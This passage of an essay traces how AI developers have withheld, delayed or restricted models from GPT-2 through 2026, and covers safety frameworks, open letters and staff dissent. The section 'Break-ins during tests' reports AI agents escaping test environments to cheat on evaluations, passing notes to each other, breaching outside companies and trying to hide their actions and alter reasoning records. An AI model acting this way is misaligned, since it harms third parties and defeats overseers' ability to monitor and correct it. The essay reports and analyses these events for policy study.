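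Ashurst and colleagues reasonably point out that one year with little guidance was too short to judge the idea. Organisers have since made ethics questions a routine part of submitting a paper, and most authors probably no longer find them strange. This is a real change from the years Birhane's team studied, but it amounts to a weak norm of disclosure. There is little sign that it has led authors to delay, limit or abandon their work.

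The reader who criticised Hullman's suggestion also proposed a better test, which would excuse a random half of NeurIPS papers from the requirement and check a year later whether their effects were any worse. The effects of a single paper would be hard to measure, but researchers could compare how often the two groups restricted access to a model, removed dangerous details or changed their plans. NeurIPS already runs randomised experiments on its reviewing process, so it has relevant experience.

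Even a successful trial would provide little evidence about the most capable systems, because frontier AI companies now usually describe new models in their own reports, which no conference reviews. In 2020, by contrast, OpenAI submitted its GPT-3 paper to NeurIPS and wrote the longest impact statement of the year.

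## Decisions by AI developers to withhold or delay publication

A decision to withhold or delay a model is better evidence of caution than an impact statement, because the developer gives up users, income or credit. An author can describe a danger in an impact statement and still publish the work. Most of the examples are language models, starting with GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019.

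### The Oxford report on misuse

The idea of withholding AI research came from people who had already been studying misuse. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), which followed a February 2017 workshop in Oxford, described how criminals, governments and others might use AI to attack people. It recommended that researchers consider such dangers when choosing what to study, and alert the relevant people when they could foresee a harmful use. It also proposed exploring alternatives to full openness. One was to assess the risks of a result before publishing it, at least in areas of special concern. Another was central access licensing, in which people use a system through its developer's service without receiving a copy.

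The 26 authors offered these as topics for further research, and their report was not binding. But three of them, Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, also helped write OpenAI's announcement a year later, so the restraint that followed was a cultivated norm from the start.

### GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. Given an opening sentence, it could often continue coherently for a page, although it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that OpenAI withheld the full model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate abuse and spam. OpenAI also withheld the training data and code.

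OpenAI called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other groups could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the matter. In 1939, Frédéric Joliot refused to keep fission results secret, partly because he thought others would publish anyway. OpenAI expected the same but still withheld the model, though it was risking much less.

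In May, OpenAI adopted staged release, the practice of publishing a model in steps and watching for harm between them. The version it had published in February had 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, then the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Universities studied the larger versions in the meantime.

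OpenAI reported the findings when it released the full model. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of text from the three larger versions at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, so the full model's text was only slightly more credible than the next largest version's. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, a rate OpenAI considered too low to rely on the detector alone. The company had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

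Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, doubted that this monitoring was reliable, since it focused on online communities and could not reveal private plans. The lack of known misuse also doesn't show whether the delay helped. The delay may have prevented harm, or the model, which made errors such as writing about underwater fires, may never have been much use to propagandists.

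Some colleagues called the decision a smart precaution and others called it a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) summarised a case study that objected on practical grounds that independent researchers could not properly evaluate a model they did not have, and that withholding it delayed useful applications. Once the model was available, a doctor at Imperial College London needed only 24 hours to adapt it to write scientific abstracts.

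### Who copied the restraint

By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. By then, the software company Hugging Face had also decided not to release the large model. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had initially withheld the large versions of Grover, a similar system, and the start-up AI21 Labs had published only a small version of its own model.

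Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to publish a copy of the full-size GPT-2 but changed his mind after discussing it with others. In *Addendum*, a post evaluating his copy, he conceded that it might not be very useful for generating text, but argued that someone could save computing time by building on it and that releasing it would undermine his message. Leahy had no employer or regulator to satisfy and gave up some fame, so this is one of the clearer cases of a researcher responding to what others in the field thought.

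Within days of OpenAI's August update, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published their own full-size copy of the model. They put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing and argued that publication would help people counter machine-written text. If publishing was a mistake, this is an example of the unilateralist's curse. OpenAI continued with its schedule for more than two months, although others had by then released larger models. It said it wanted to give the community a test case of a complete staged release, so by the end it was demonstrating a procedure more than withholding the model.

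In its technical report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI concluded that coordination between organisations was difficult but possible. Developers did not know whom to contact elsewhere, and had to talk candidly about proprietary systems once they made contact. OpenAI recommended frameworks for weighing trade-offs, shared infrastructure for analysing risks and better communication channels between organisations.

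Leahy evidently accepted the norm for one model but not for later ones. In 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that published increasingly large language models, and he argued that safety researchers needed access to them.

### Proposals for deciding what to release

*Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) proposes options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Developers can choose how much to release, from a rough description to a program that anyone can run, and who gets access to it. They can also choose when to release it, for example by reviewing the risk every two months or waiting until someone else publishes. The Face2Face researchers described their method for changing a person's expressions on video but did not release the code.

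Delay matters because of what Ovadya and Whittlestone call the access ratchet. Once a hazardous technique is easy to use and profitable for criminals, nobody can make it obscure again. A developer can correct an overlong delay by publishing, but cannot take back a model published too early. Developers of computer security tools already used timed disclosure, which lets a software company repair a flaw before the deadline, but no equivalent repair exists for people's tendency to believe a convincing article.

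They also described several ways in which restraint can fail:

- Two harmless pieces of research may be dangerous in combination.
- Research may advance so gradually that nobody can say which paper crossed the line.
- The goal of a whole field may be hazardous, since a program that converses convincingly can comfort people or manipulate them.
- A group that ignores the agreement may gain an advantage over those that keep it.

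One careful laboratory cannot solve any of these problems, so Ovadya and Whittlestone suggested paying experts to assess risks and creating a system to vet people who ask for access. At the time, researchers often vetted applicants themselves by looking them up online.

Hagendorff used the term "forbidden knowledge" for findings too sensitive or dangerous to produce or share freely. He sorted what a researcher might disclose into eight grades, from an idea through pseudocode (an outline of a program) and a trained model to a finished product. The developers of Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players, published only pseudocode because they thought releasing the full program would do more harm than good. Hagendorff also listed the likely side effects of each kind of control. For instance, researchers who have to assess their own work may play down the risks, and central licensing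 concentrates power in a few organisations.

He gave two answers to researchers who say that if they don't do something, someone else will. The first is that other people only *might* do it, and the second is that studies of moral behaviour suggest both restraint and the lack of it are contagious. The events of 2019 lend some support to both answers. Several groups imitated OpenAI, but one group that did not was enough to make a full-size model public.

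In early 2019, the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, held a dinner with OpenAI to discuss publication norms. It then began a project to draw up questions for researchers to ask before publishing. In 2021 it recommended that research leaders consider harmful consequences earlier in a project and praise staff who identify them, and that conferences review risky papers separately. Praise is an easy way to cultivate a norm, but the recommendations were not binding, and by then the leading companies were changing their publication habits for other reasons.

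### Caution or trade secrecy?

In 2020, OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, through a central service and did not publish the weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. This was close to the licensing that Brundage and his co-authors had suggested, and it also gave OpenAI a good way to charge customers. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, architecture, data and training method, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time.

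Secrecy has since become routine. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that in June 2026 OpenAI again withheld the size, architecture, data and methods of a new model, GPT-5.6, while describing its safeguards in detail. The company wanted to sell the model as widely as possible. A developer afraid of what a model can do would normally restrict its use first, so withholding these details looks more like an effort to protect trade secrets than a response to danger. A developer can have both motives, however, because a published training method may help a reckless developer as well as a commercial rival.

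Several kinds of evidence could help distinguish caution from commercial self-interest. A company that withholds work out of caution would likely accept lost sales, let outside evaluators examine what it withholds, publish safety methods even when competitors can use them, and release other details once the danger has passed. Internal records from before the decision would be better evidence, but outsiders rarely see them unless someone leaks them or a court orders their disclosure.

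### The case for publishing

Supporters of open release have good reasons for it. Openness lets other researchers check the work and, as Ovadya and Whittlestone noted, spreads its benefits. Secrecy gives a few organisations control over how the technology develops, and withholding a model can make it seem more threatening than it is. Defenders may need the same tools as attackers, and university researchers who cannot examine a model have to trust the company's account of it.

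These arguments are strongest when a model adds little to what attackers can already do, which may well have been true of GPT-2. They are weaker for a model that can break into computers by itself. The critics are right that a developer should not be the only one to check a model it restricts, but it can meet that objection by giving independent testers access.

### Leaving dangerous data out

Some developers of biological models have compromised by removing hazardous material from the training data and then publishing the model. EvolutionaryScale did this in 2024 with the open version of ESM3, a protein model, leaving out viral sequences and some others of concern. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit laboratory in California, followed in February 2025 with Evo 2, which it trained on DNA from a vast range of organisms but not from viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex life. Arc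 published the weights, code and data, and reported that the model performed poorly on the excluded viruses, as intended.

Like containment, this kind of caution hardly conflicts with scientific openness. A laboratory that mainly wants to study other things also gives up little by exercising it, though virologists lose a tool that might help them design vaccines.

The protection is limited, because later in 2025 James Black and colleagues recovered some of the missing ability by training Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans. Filtering training data may work better in language models. In 2025, EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute filtered hazardous biology out of a small language model's training text, and the model still lacked that knowledge after considerable further training on the subject. However, it could still use dangerous information included in a question.

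Most developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, take fewer precautions or take them only before release. OpenAI twice postponed an open-weight model in the summer of 2025, the second time for more safety tests. It had filtered some hazardous data from the training text, and its staff tried to make the model dangerous before publishing it that August. The Chinese company DeepSeek, by contrast, announced its R1 reasoning model and released the weights on the same day in January 2025. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they have published its weights. They can't watch for misuse or stop users from removing the model's safeguards.

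### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model to date, but declined to sell it to the public. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to selected organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they use it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, after a 24-hour review to check that it would not damage the company's own systems.

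The decision meets some of the criteria for caution. Anthropic withheld a valuable product from general release, published a long report on its abilities and faults, and let outside groups test it. According to a footnote, the restriction went beyond what the company's Responsible Scaling Policy required, so the policy would not oblige Anthropic to do the same next time.

Sceptics see a commercial motive. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who accused the company of describing its product as a munition and calling it "a brand". David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic of using fear to win favourable regulation. A reputation for dangerous power may attract customers, but a company interested only in publicity could have issued the same warnings and sold the model anyway.

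The public got a similar model nine weeks after the April announcement. Asia Times dates the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to 9 June. The Brennan Center (2026) calls Fable 5 the "publicly accessible version" of Mythos 5, with safeguards meant to block its hacking abilities. Anthropic has withheld the less restricted versions from the public for longer, selling these more hazardous models only to selected customers. In November, it still offered Mythos 5.2 only to vetted security teams and biologists, at $8 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $40 per million output tokens (*Claude Mythos 5.2*).

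The decision is also weaker evidence of a norm across the field than it may seem, because the same few people account for much of the field's best-known restraint. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and another of its founders, Jack Clark, both worked on the 2018 report and the GPT-2 announcement.

### The US government's limits in 2026

On the evening of 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company considered the method minor and thought other companies' models could do the same things. Anthropic later said that researchers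 at Amazon had found the method (MLex, 2026).

Anthropic said governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Some observers suspected retaliation, because the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. It initially cleared Mythos 5 only for American organisations.

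Anthropic restricted access to hacking abilities according to who the customer was and what they wanted to do, while the government's export order restricted it by nationality. The order would exclude a British hospital's security team but not an American criminal.

OpenAI faced a milder version of the same pressure. On 26 June, it limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said it did so at the government's request and that such limits should not become the long-term default, because they kept good tools from people who needed them, including defenders. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff much the same. The company plainly would have preferred a wider release, so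 it was complying with a request rather than following a norm of caution.

An executive order that month had called for a "voluntary framework" for reviewing advanced models. Just Security notes that the order disclaims any mandatory licensing. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* considers the framework voluntary in name only. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found in October that the government had still not published the framework. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview two months before the order, so the order cannot explain that decision. From now on, a company that delays a model may be doing so simply because it expects officials to object.

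Governments have less power over open-weight models. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings leave the US government only a narrow legal path to regulating them. Restraint by developers would therefore matter most for open-weight models, which are the hardest to recall, but it has been least common with these models.

### How long restraint lasts

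| Restriction | Who chose it | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Full version of GPT-2 | OpenAI | Almost nine months |
| Public access to a model of Mythos Preview's class | Anthropic | Nine weeks, until Fable 5 |
| Mythos models without Fable's safeguards | Anthropic, with government limits from June | Since April 2026, still in force in November |
| All access to Fable 5 | US government | 18 days |
| GPT-5.6 beyond about 20 companies | OpenAI, at the government's request | Planned to last weeks |

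Few developers have chosen to withhold their work for long. At least five groups, counting Leahy, held work back in 2019, but they did not form a lasting agreement. In 2026, Anthropic restricted its strongest model on its own initiative, while OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at officials' request. Some laboratories also leave dangerous biological data out of their models. There is little sign that researchers disapprove of colleagues who release a model without such precautions, and in 2019 OpenAI drew criticism for its caution. Some developers practice restraint, but it falls short of a professional norm.

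The unilateralist's curse implies that restraint is likely to end sooner when more groups can reproduce the work. If each group has an independent 5 percent chance of publishing a copy in any month, the chance that no copy is public after six months falls from about 74 percent with one group to 21 percent with five. Actual delays have sometimes been longer because large models are expensive. BLOOM, an open model of GPT-3's size, appeared in July 2022, about two years after GPT-3.

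After a single open release, developers lose most of their control over access. The developers of DeepNude, an app that made fake nude pictures of women, withdrew it in 2019, but it remained available on other websites. Yet a release does not undo everything a delay achieved. The copy may be worse than the original or too expensive for most people to run, and defenders may have used the delay to prepare. If a Glasswing partner used Mythos Preview to find and repair a browser flaw, attackers with an equally capable open model cannot exploit that flaw against anyone who has installed the update.

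## How staff and companies have acted under competition, 2023–2026

Executives decide whether to withhold a model, but they depend on researchers whom rivals would gladly hire. Since 2023, many of these researchers have signed public statements about the dangers of AI. Signing usually requires far less sacrifice than delaying a model, so the later actions of the signatories and their employers are better evidence of a norm of caution.

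### Open letters from 2023 and 2024

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all laboratories to pause training more powerful systems for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, but most of them were not training such systems. As far as anyone knows, no leading developer paused. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced a new AI company, xAI, that July.

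Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about later models from the weak models of the time. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair objection to pausing for the sake of research, but a pause might also have given governments time to write rules. Amodei had a stake in the question, since he ran one of the companies that would have had to stop.

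In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement committed them to nothing specific, but it probably made the subject harder to ridicule, because worried researchers at these companies could now quote their own chief executive.

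Criticising an employer was riskier. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism and to let staff report concerns anonymously to directors, regulators and independent experts. They also asked for protection for people who went public after other channels failed. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

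One of the others, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI that spring without signing an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company. He expected to lose shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped its threat to former employees' shares in May, after Vox exposed it, but Kokotajlo could not have known it would when he refused to sign. His decision is better evidence of conviction than any of the signatures. The exit agreements also show how a company can weaken a norm by keeping colleagues from hearing about conduct they might disapprove of.

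### What 1,171 employees asked for in 2026

Two years later, staff openly signed *Pacing the Frontier* alongside their bosses. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures at its release on 28 July, and the *Pacing the Frontier* website later listed 1,171. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not sign, but he said the same day that developers might need to slow down voluntarily, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

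The signatories feared that companies would soon automate AI research, and that AI would then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow". They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

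People could sign this statement in either an assurance game, where each company would hold back if it could count on the others, or a prisoner's dilemma, where each would race even if the others held back. In both, they would rather everyone held back than everyone raced. The difference shows only when a company can verify that its rivals are holding back and must decide whether to do the same.

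John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the statement because it helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. He also wanted laboratories to "start designing these mechanisms voluntarily" before the government became involved.

Scientists at two rival companies have begun to discuss common limits publicly. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. He proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that each company cross a limit only once it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with his company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities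 for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He considers loss a useful research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

Loss does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models improve by trial and error. A company could therefore stay within a limit on loss while making its models much more capable. Still, laboratories rarely share this kind of data, and both companies gave up a little secrecy to discuss how a limit might work.

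### How safety frameworks tie precautions to tests

Companies had already made more specific promises in their frontier safety frameworks, which are public policies on how they will respond as their models become more dangerous. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies promised governments they would publish frameworks.

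A typical framework names a dangerous capability, such as helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The company tests its models for that capability. If a model has it, or the company cannot rule it out, the company must have certain safeguards ready before release. These usually include filters that block dangerous answers and security measures to prevent theft of the model's weights. For the most dangerous capabilities, some frameworks also require safeguards during development.

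Companies can make these judgements in a hurry. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, senior safety staff at Anthropic warned Amodei in February 2025, days before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that without the right safeguards the model might help people create bioweapons. Anthropic decided that its existing level of safeguards was sufficient and released the model on 24 February. In May, it applied a stricter level for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold that required it. The company's safety framework changed what it did in May but did not prevent it from selling the model.

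The three companies have since revised their frameworks, and the table shows the most important changes.

| Revision | Strengthened | Weakened or made conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Added the danger of models deceiving the people who oversee them | Presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, of little value if only one company adopts them |
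| OpenAI, April 2025 | Set out safeguards for two levels of danger, the higher of which applies during development | Stopped tracking persuasion as a category; allowed weaker requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | No major addition | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves its security must stop |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Added harmful manipulation, and safety reviews for some large internal uses | No major change |
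| Anthropic, February 2026 | Promised regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases | Dropped its promise to stop training on its own if safeguards were inadequate |

In general, the companies added dangers to watch for and reports to publish, but weakened the promises that could have made them fall behind competitors. OpenAI said that before relaxing its requirements, it would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the danger. Anthropic now promises to delay development only if its leaders believe both that it is ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Kaplan told *Time* that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training on its own.

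There is a reasonable case for making safety promises depend on what competitors do. A careful company that stops alone may give the lead to a careless one, and a promise that the company would break under pressure protects nobody. But when several companies make conditional promises, one that releases a dangerous model without safeguards gives the others a reason to relax theirs. And if a promise to delay applies only to the leader, two companies that each believe the other is ahead are both free to continue.

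The frameworks are also no longer purely voluntary. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. In September, Fortune reported that an AI watchdog had alleged that OpenAI may have broken the law with its latest releases.

### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an attack by an autonomous AI agent. The attackers turned out to be OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment to cheat on an internal evaluation. Gioino (2026) recounts in *'We can't trust them completely'* that the agents had been passing notes to one another for months and had also breached a second company. Sam Manning of the think tank GovAI said the agents had tried to hide what they had done and alter the records of their reasoning.

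At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked three companies while it was testing them. By 9 September, it had reported four such incidents, not counting one reported by the UK AI Security Institute. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explained that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models then discounted evidence that their targets were real. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had also confirmed break-ins by their models during tests.

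Both OpenAI and Anthropic admitted running the models without some of their usual safeguards. OpenAI said it had intentionally left its safeguards off, and its own report showed that its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. Anthropic ran its models without the safety monitoring it uses on public versions.

Testers have good reason to switch off a model's refusals, since they want to know the most it can do. They have less reason to switch off the monitoring, and they need a reliable barrier between the model and other people's computers. This was a failure of containment, the kind of caution that biologists accepted most readily because it let their work continue. The frameworks did not prevent it. They concentrate on releases, and these models were still inside the companies or with testers.

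The disclosures were fairly candid once they came. But OpenAI could hardly have kept the first attack quiet, because Hugging Face reported it before OpenAI publicly identified its own models as the attackers. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said in September that the company still had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents, and that he would prefer it to have one.

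### Training pauses and new controls

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. Anthropic announced around the start of September that it had paused training unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that each company also asked outside groups to review what had happened.

OpenAI introduced monitoring meant to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes, with an automatic pause if they cannot resolve the problem by then. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent escape attempts and ends the task. It also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default and had been moving about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

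In June, Anthropic argued that a pause by a single laboratory would only change who was in the lead (Quartz, 2026). Two months later, both companies had paused some of their work without any agreement between them. Companies can evidently tolerate a delay of a few weeks, even when they are reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public.

But the pauses show little about what the companies would do if restraint were expensive. On 27 August, ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026) reported Altman's assurance that safety mattered more than momentum. A week later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a generational leap. The biologists' 1974 moratorium lasted about seven months, at a time when nobody had found any harm from their experiments.

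It is also unclear what caused the pauses. Some people in the industry credited *Pacing the Frontier*, which had appeared shortly before. The companies had also just suffered an embarrassing failure and may have needed time to repair their test systems. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but told Nolan that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

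In late September, OpenAI disclosed another escape, which the new controls had not prevented, and paused training for the second time in three months. Stopping after an escape may be becoming routine there. Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger* described engineers doing the opposite, carrying on after each new sign of damage.

Alan Chan of GovAI remained doubtful about how much companies reveal. He said internal models had often undergone little safety testing, and that the AI tools investigators used to review the agents' records were very unreliable.

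### Amodei and Altman call for a slowdown

Pachocki wrote on 6 September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes his hope that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace until shared safety bars are established". If they did, companies would expect their rivals to slow down and would follow their example, which is close to a norm of caution.

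On 12 September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models. His main reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that, within six to 12 months, a stronger swarm of agents like OpenAI's could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

- Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier AI company with access like an employee's.
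- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, which does not slow anything down by itself. The other two steps depend on rivals and governments. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult, presumably because competition law restricts agreements among rivals to hold back their products. Each company can follow a norm of caution on its own, but an explicit deal on speed may need a government's permission.

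Altman agreed the same day that companies had to control the pace of frontier AI development, and said OpenAI would also give outside evaluators access. Musk endorsed the essay too. But the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

Anthropic's timing and OpenAI's lobbying gave grounds for suspicion. Anthropic had first suggested in June that the world might benefit from a slowdown, only days after filing confidentially to go public, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). The New York politician Alex Bores pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat proposals in several states to require outside audits. Lobbying records are better evidence of a company's priorities than its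 chief executive's posts, although a company may oppose a badly drafted law and still favour audits.

Huo (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, also reported that OpenAI would delay its sale of shares. The company had been considering a delay since June for financial reasons, so the decision may not have been the sacrifice it looks like. The Decoder relayed a report that Altman wanted a $1 trillion valuation and that this seemed to be the main reason for waiting.

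### What happened after the calls

Anthropic at least partly kept its promise about evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reported in November that embedded evaluators had begun work. That month, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which described how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

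Cryptographers in the 1980s faced the same problem, since outsiders could not judge how much secrecy was necessary without seeing the secrets. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, and publishing its best methods might well speed up the race, but withholding them also protects the company's lead. METR at least had the right to reveal that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, which is an improvement on reports written entirely by the company. Amodei had admitted in September that in Anthropic's own reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

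There is less sign that anyone slowed down. By mid-November, the research group Epoch AI had tested newer models from both companies in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). We can't rule out that these models would have arrived even sooner without the calls for restraint. Amodei had said that progress would still seem fast, and in November he repeated that stopping or pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. He now wants a law that includes speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement entirely.

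In the same essay, Amodei explains how careful practices might spread without an agreement. When new recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Shahar Avin had suggested in 2017 that researchers' scarce skills gave them this kind of power. If Amodei is right, researchers' approval is already changing what companies do. However, he offers no data, and his company benefits from the story. The practices that attract recruits may also be those that demand less of a company. An applicant may admire a company for its good safety team and still prefer to work on its fastest-improving model.

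### Resignations and dismissals

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in the second week of September 2026, after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". According to Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, Coxon thought Anthropic was racing to be first because it believed it was the only responsible laboratory.

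This criticism matters because it concerns a careful company's motives. A company that distrusts its rivals can treat its own caution as a reason to go faster. If several companies think this way, the race will continue even if all of them are full of worried people.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon's account of the danger while staying at the company. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. OpenAI employees who signed a much milder letter in 2024 while still at the company did so anonymously. In 2026, senior staff at Anthropic could apparently say such things under their own names, although Hubinger's position may have given him more protection than a new recruit would have.

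Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown three days after the first reports of Coxon's resignation. Axios said the essay was not necessarily a direct response, and Pachocki had expressed similar worries before Coxon resigned. The resignation attracted public attention, but it may have affected when the companies made their statements more than what they said.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the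 problem was the way Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job.

Both sides agree that the dispute involved information, so the question is whether OpenAI applied a reasonable rule fairly. Outsiders can't tell without seeing the investigation's findings and the messages. An AI company has secrets it must protect, including some that would be dangerous if misused. But evaluators need people who will speak to them candidly, and less than a month earlier Altman had promised outside evaluators access to the company.

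The dismissals, whatever the reason for them, may have made other employees more cautious about talking than about building. The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the case had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Colleagues who don't know which conversation led to the dismissals may avoid all such conversations. A clear published rule on what staff may tell evaluators would reduce this effect, even if OpenAI was entirely right about the three.

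David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

### Should careful researchers leave?

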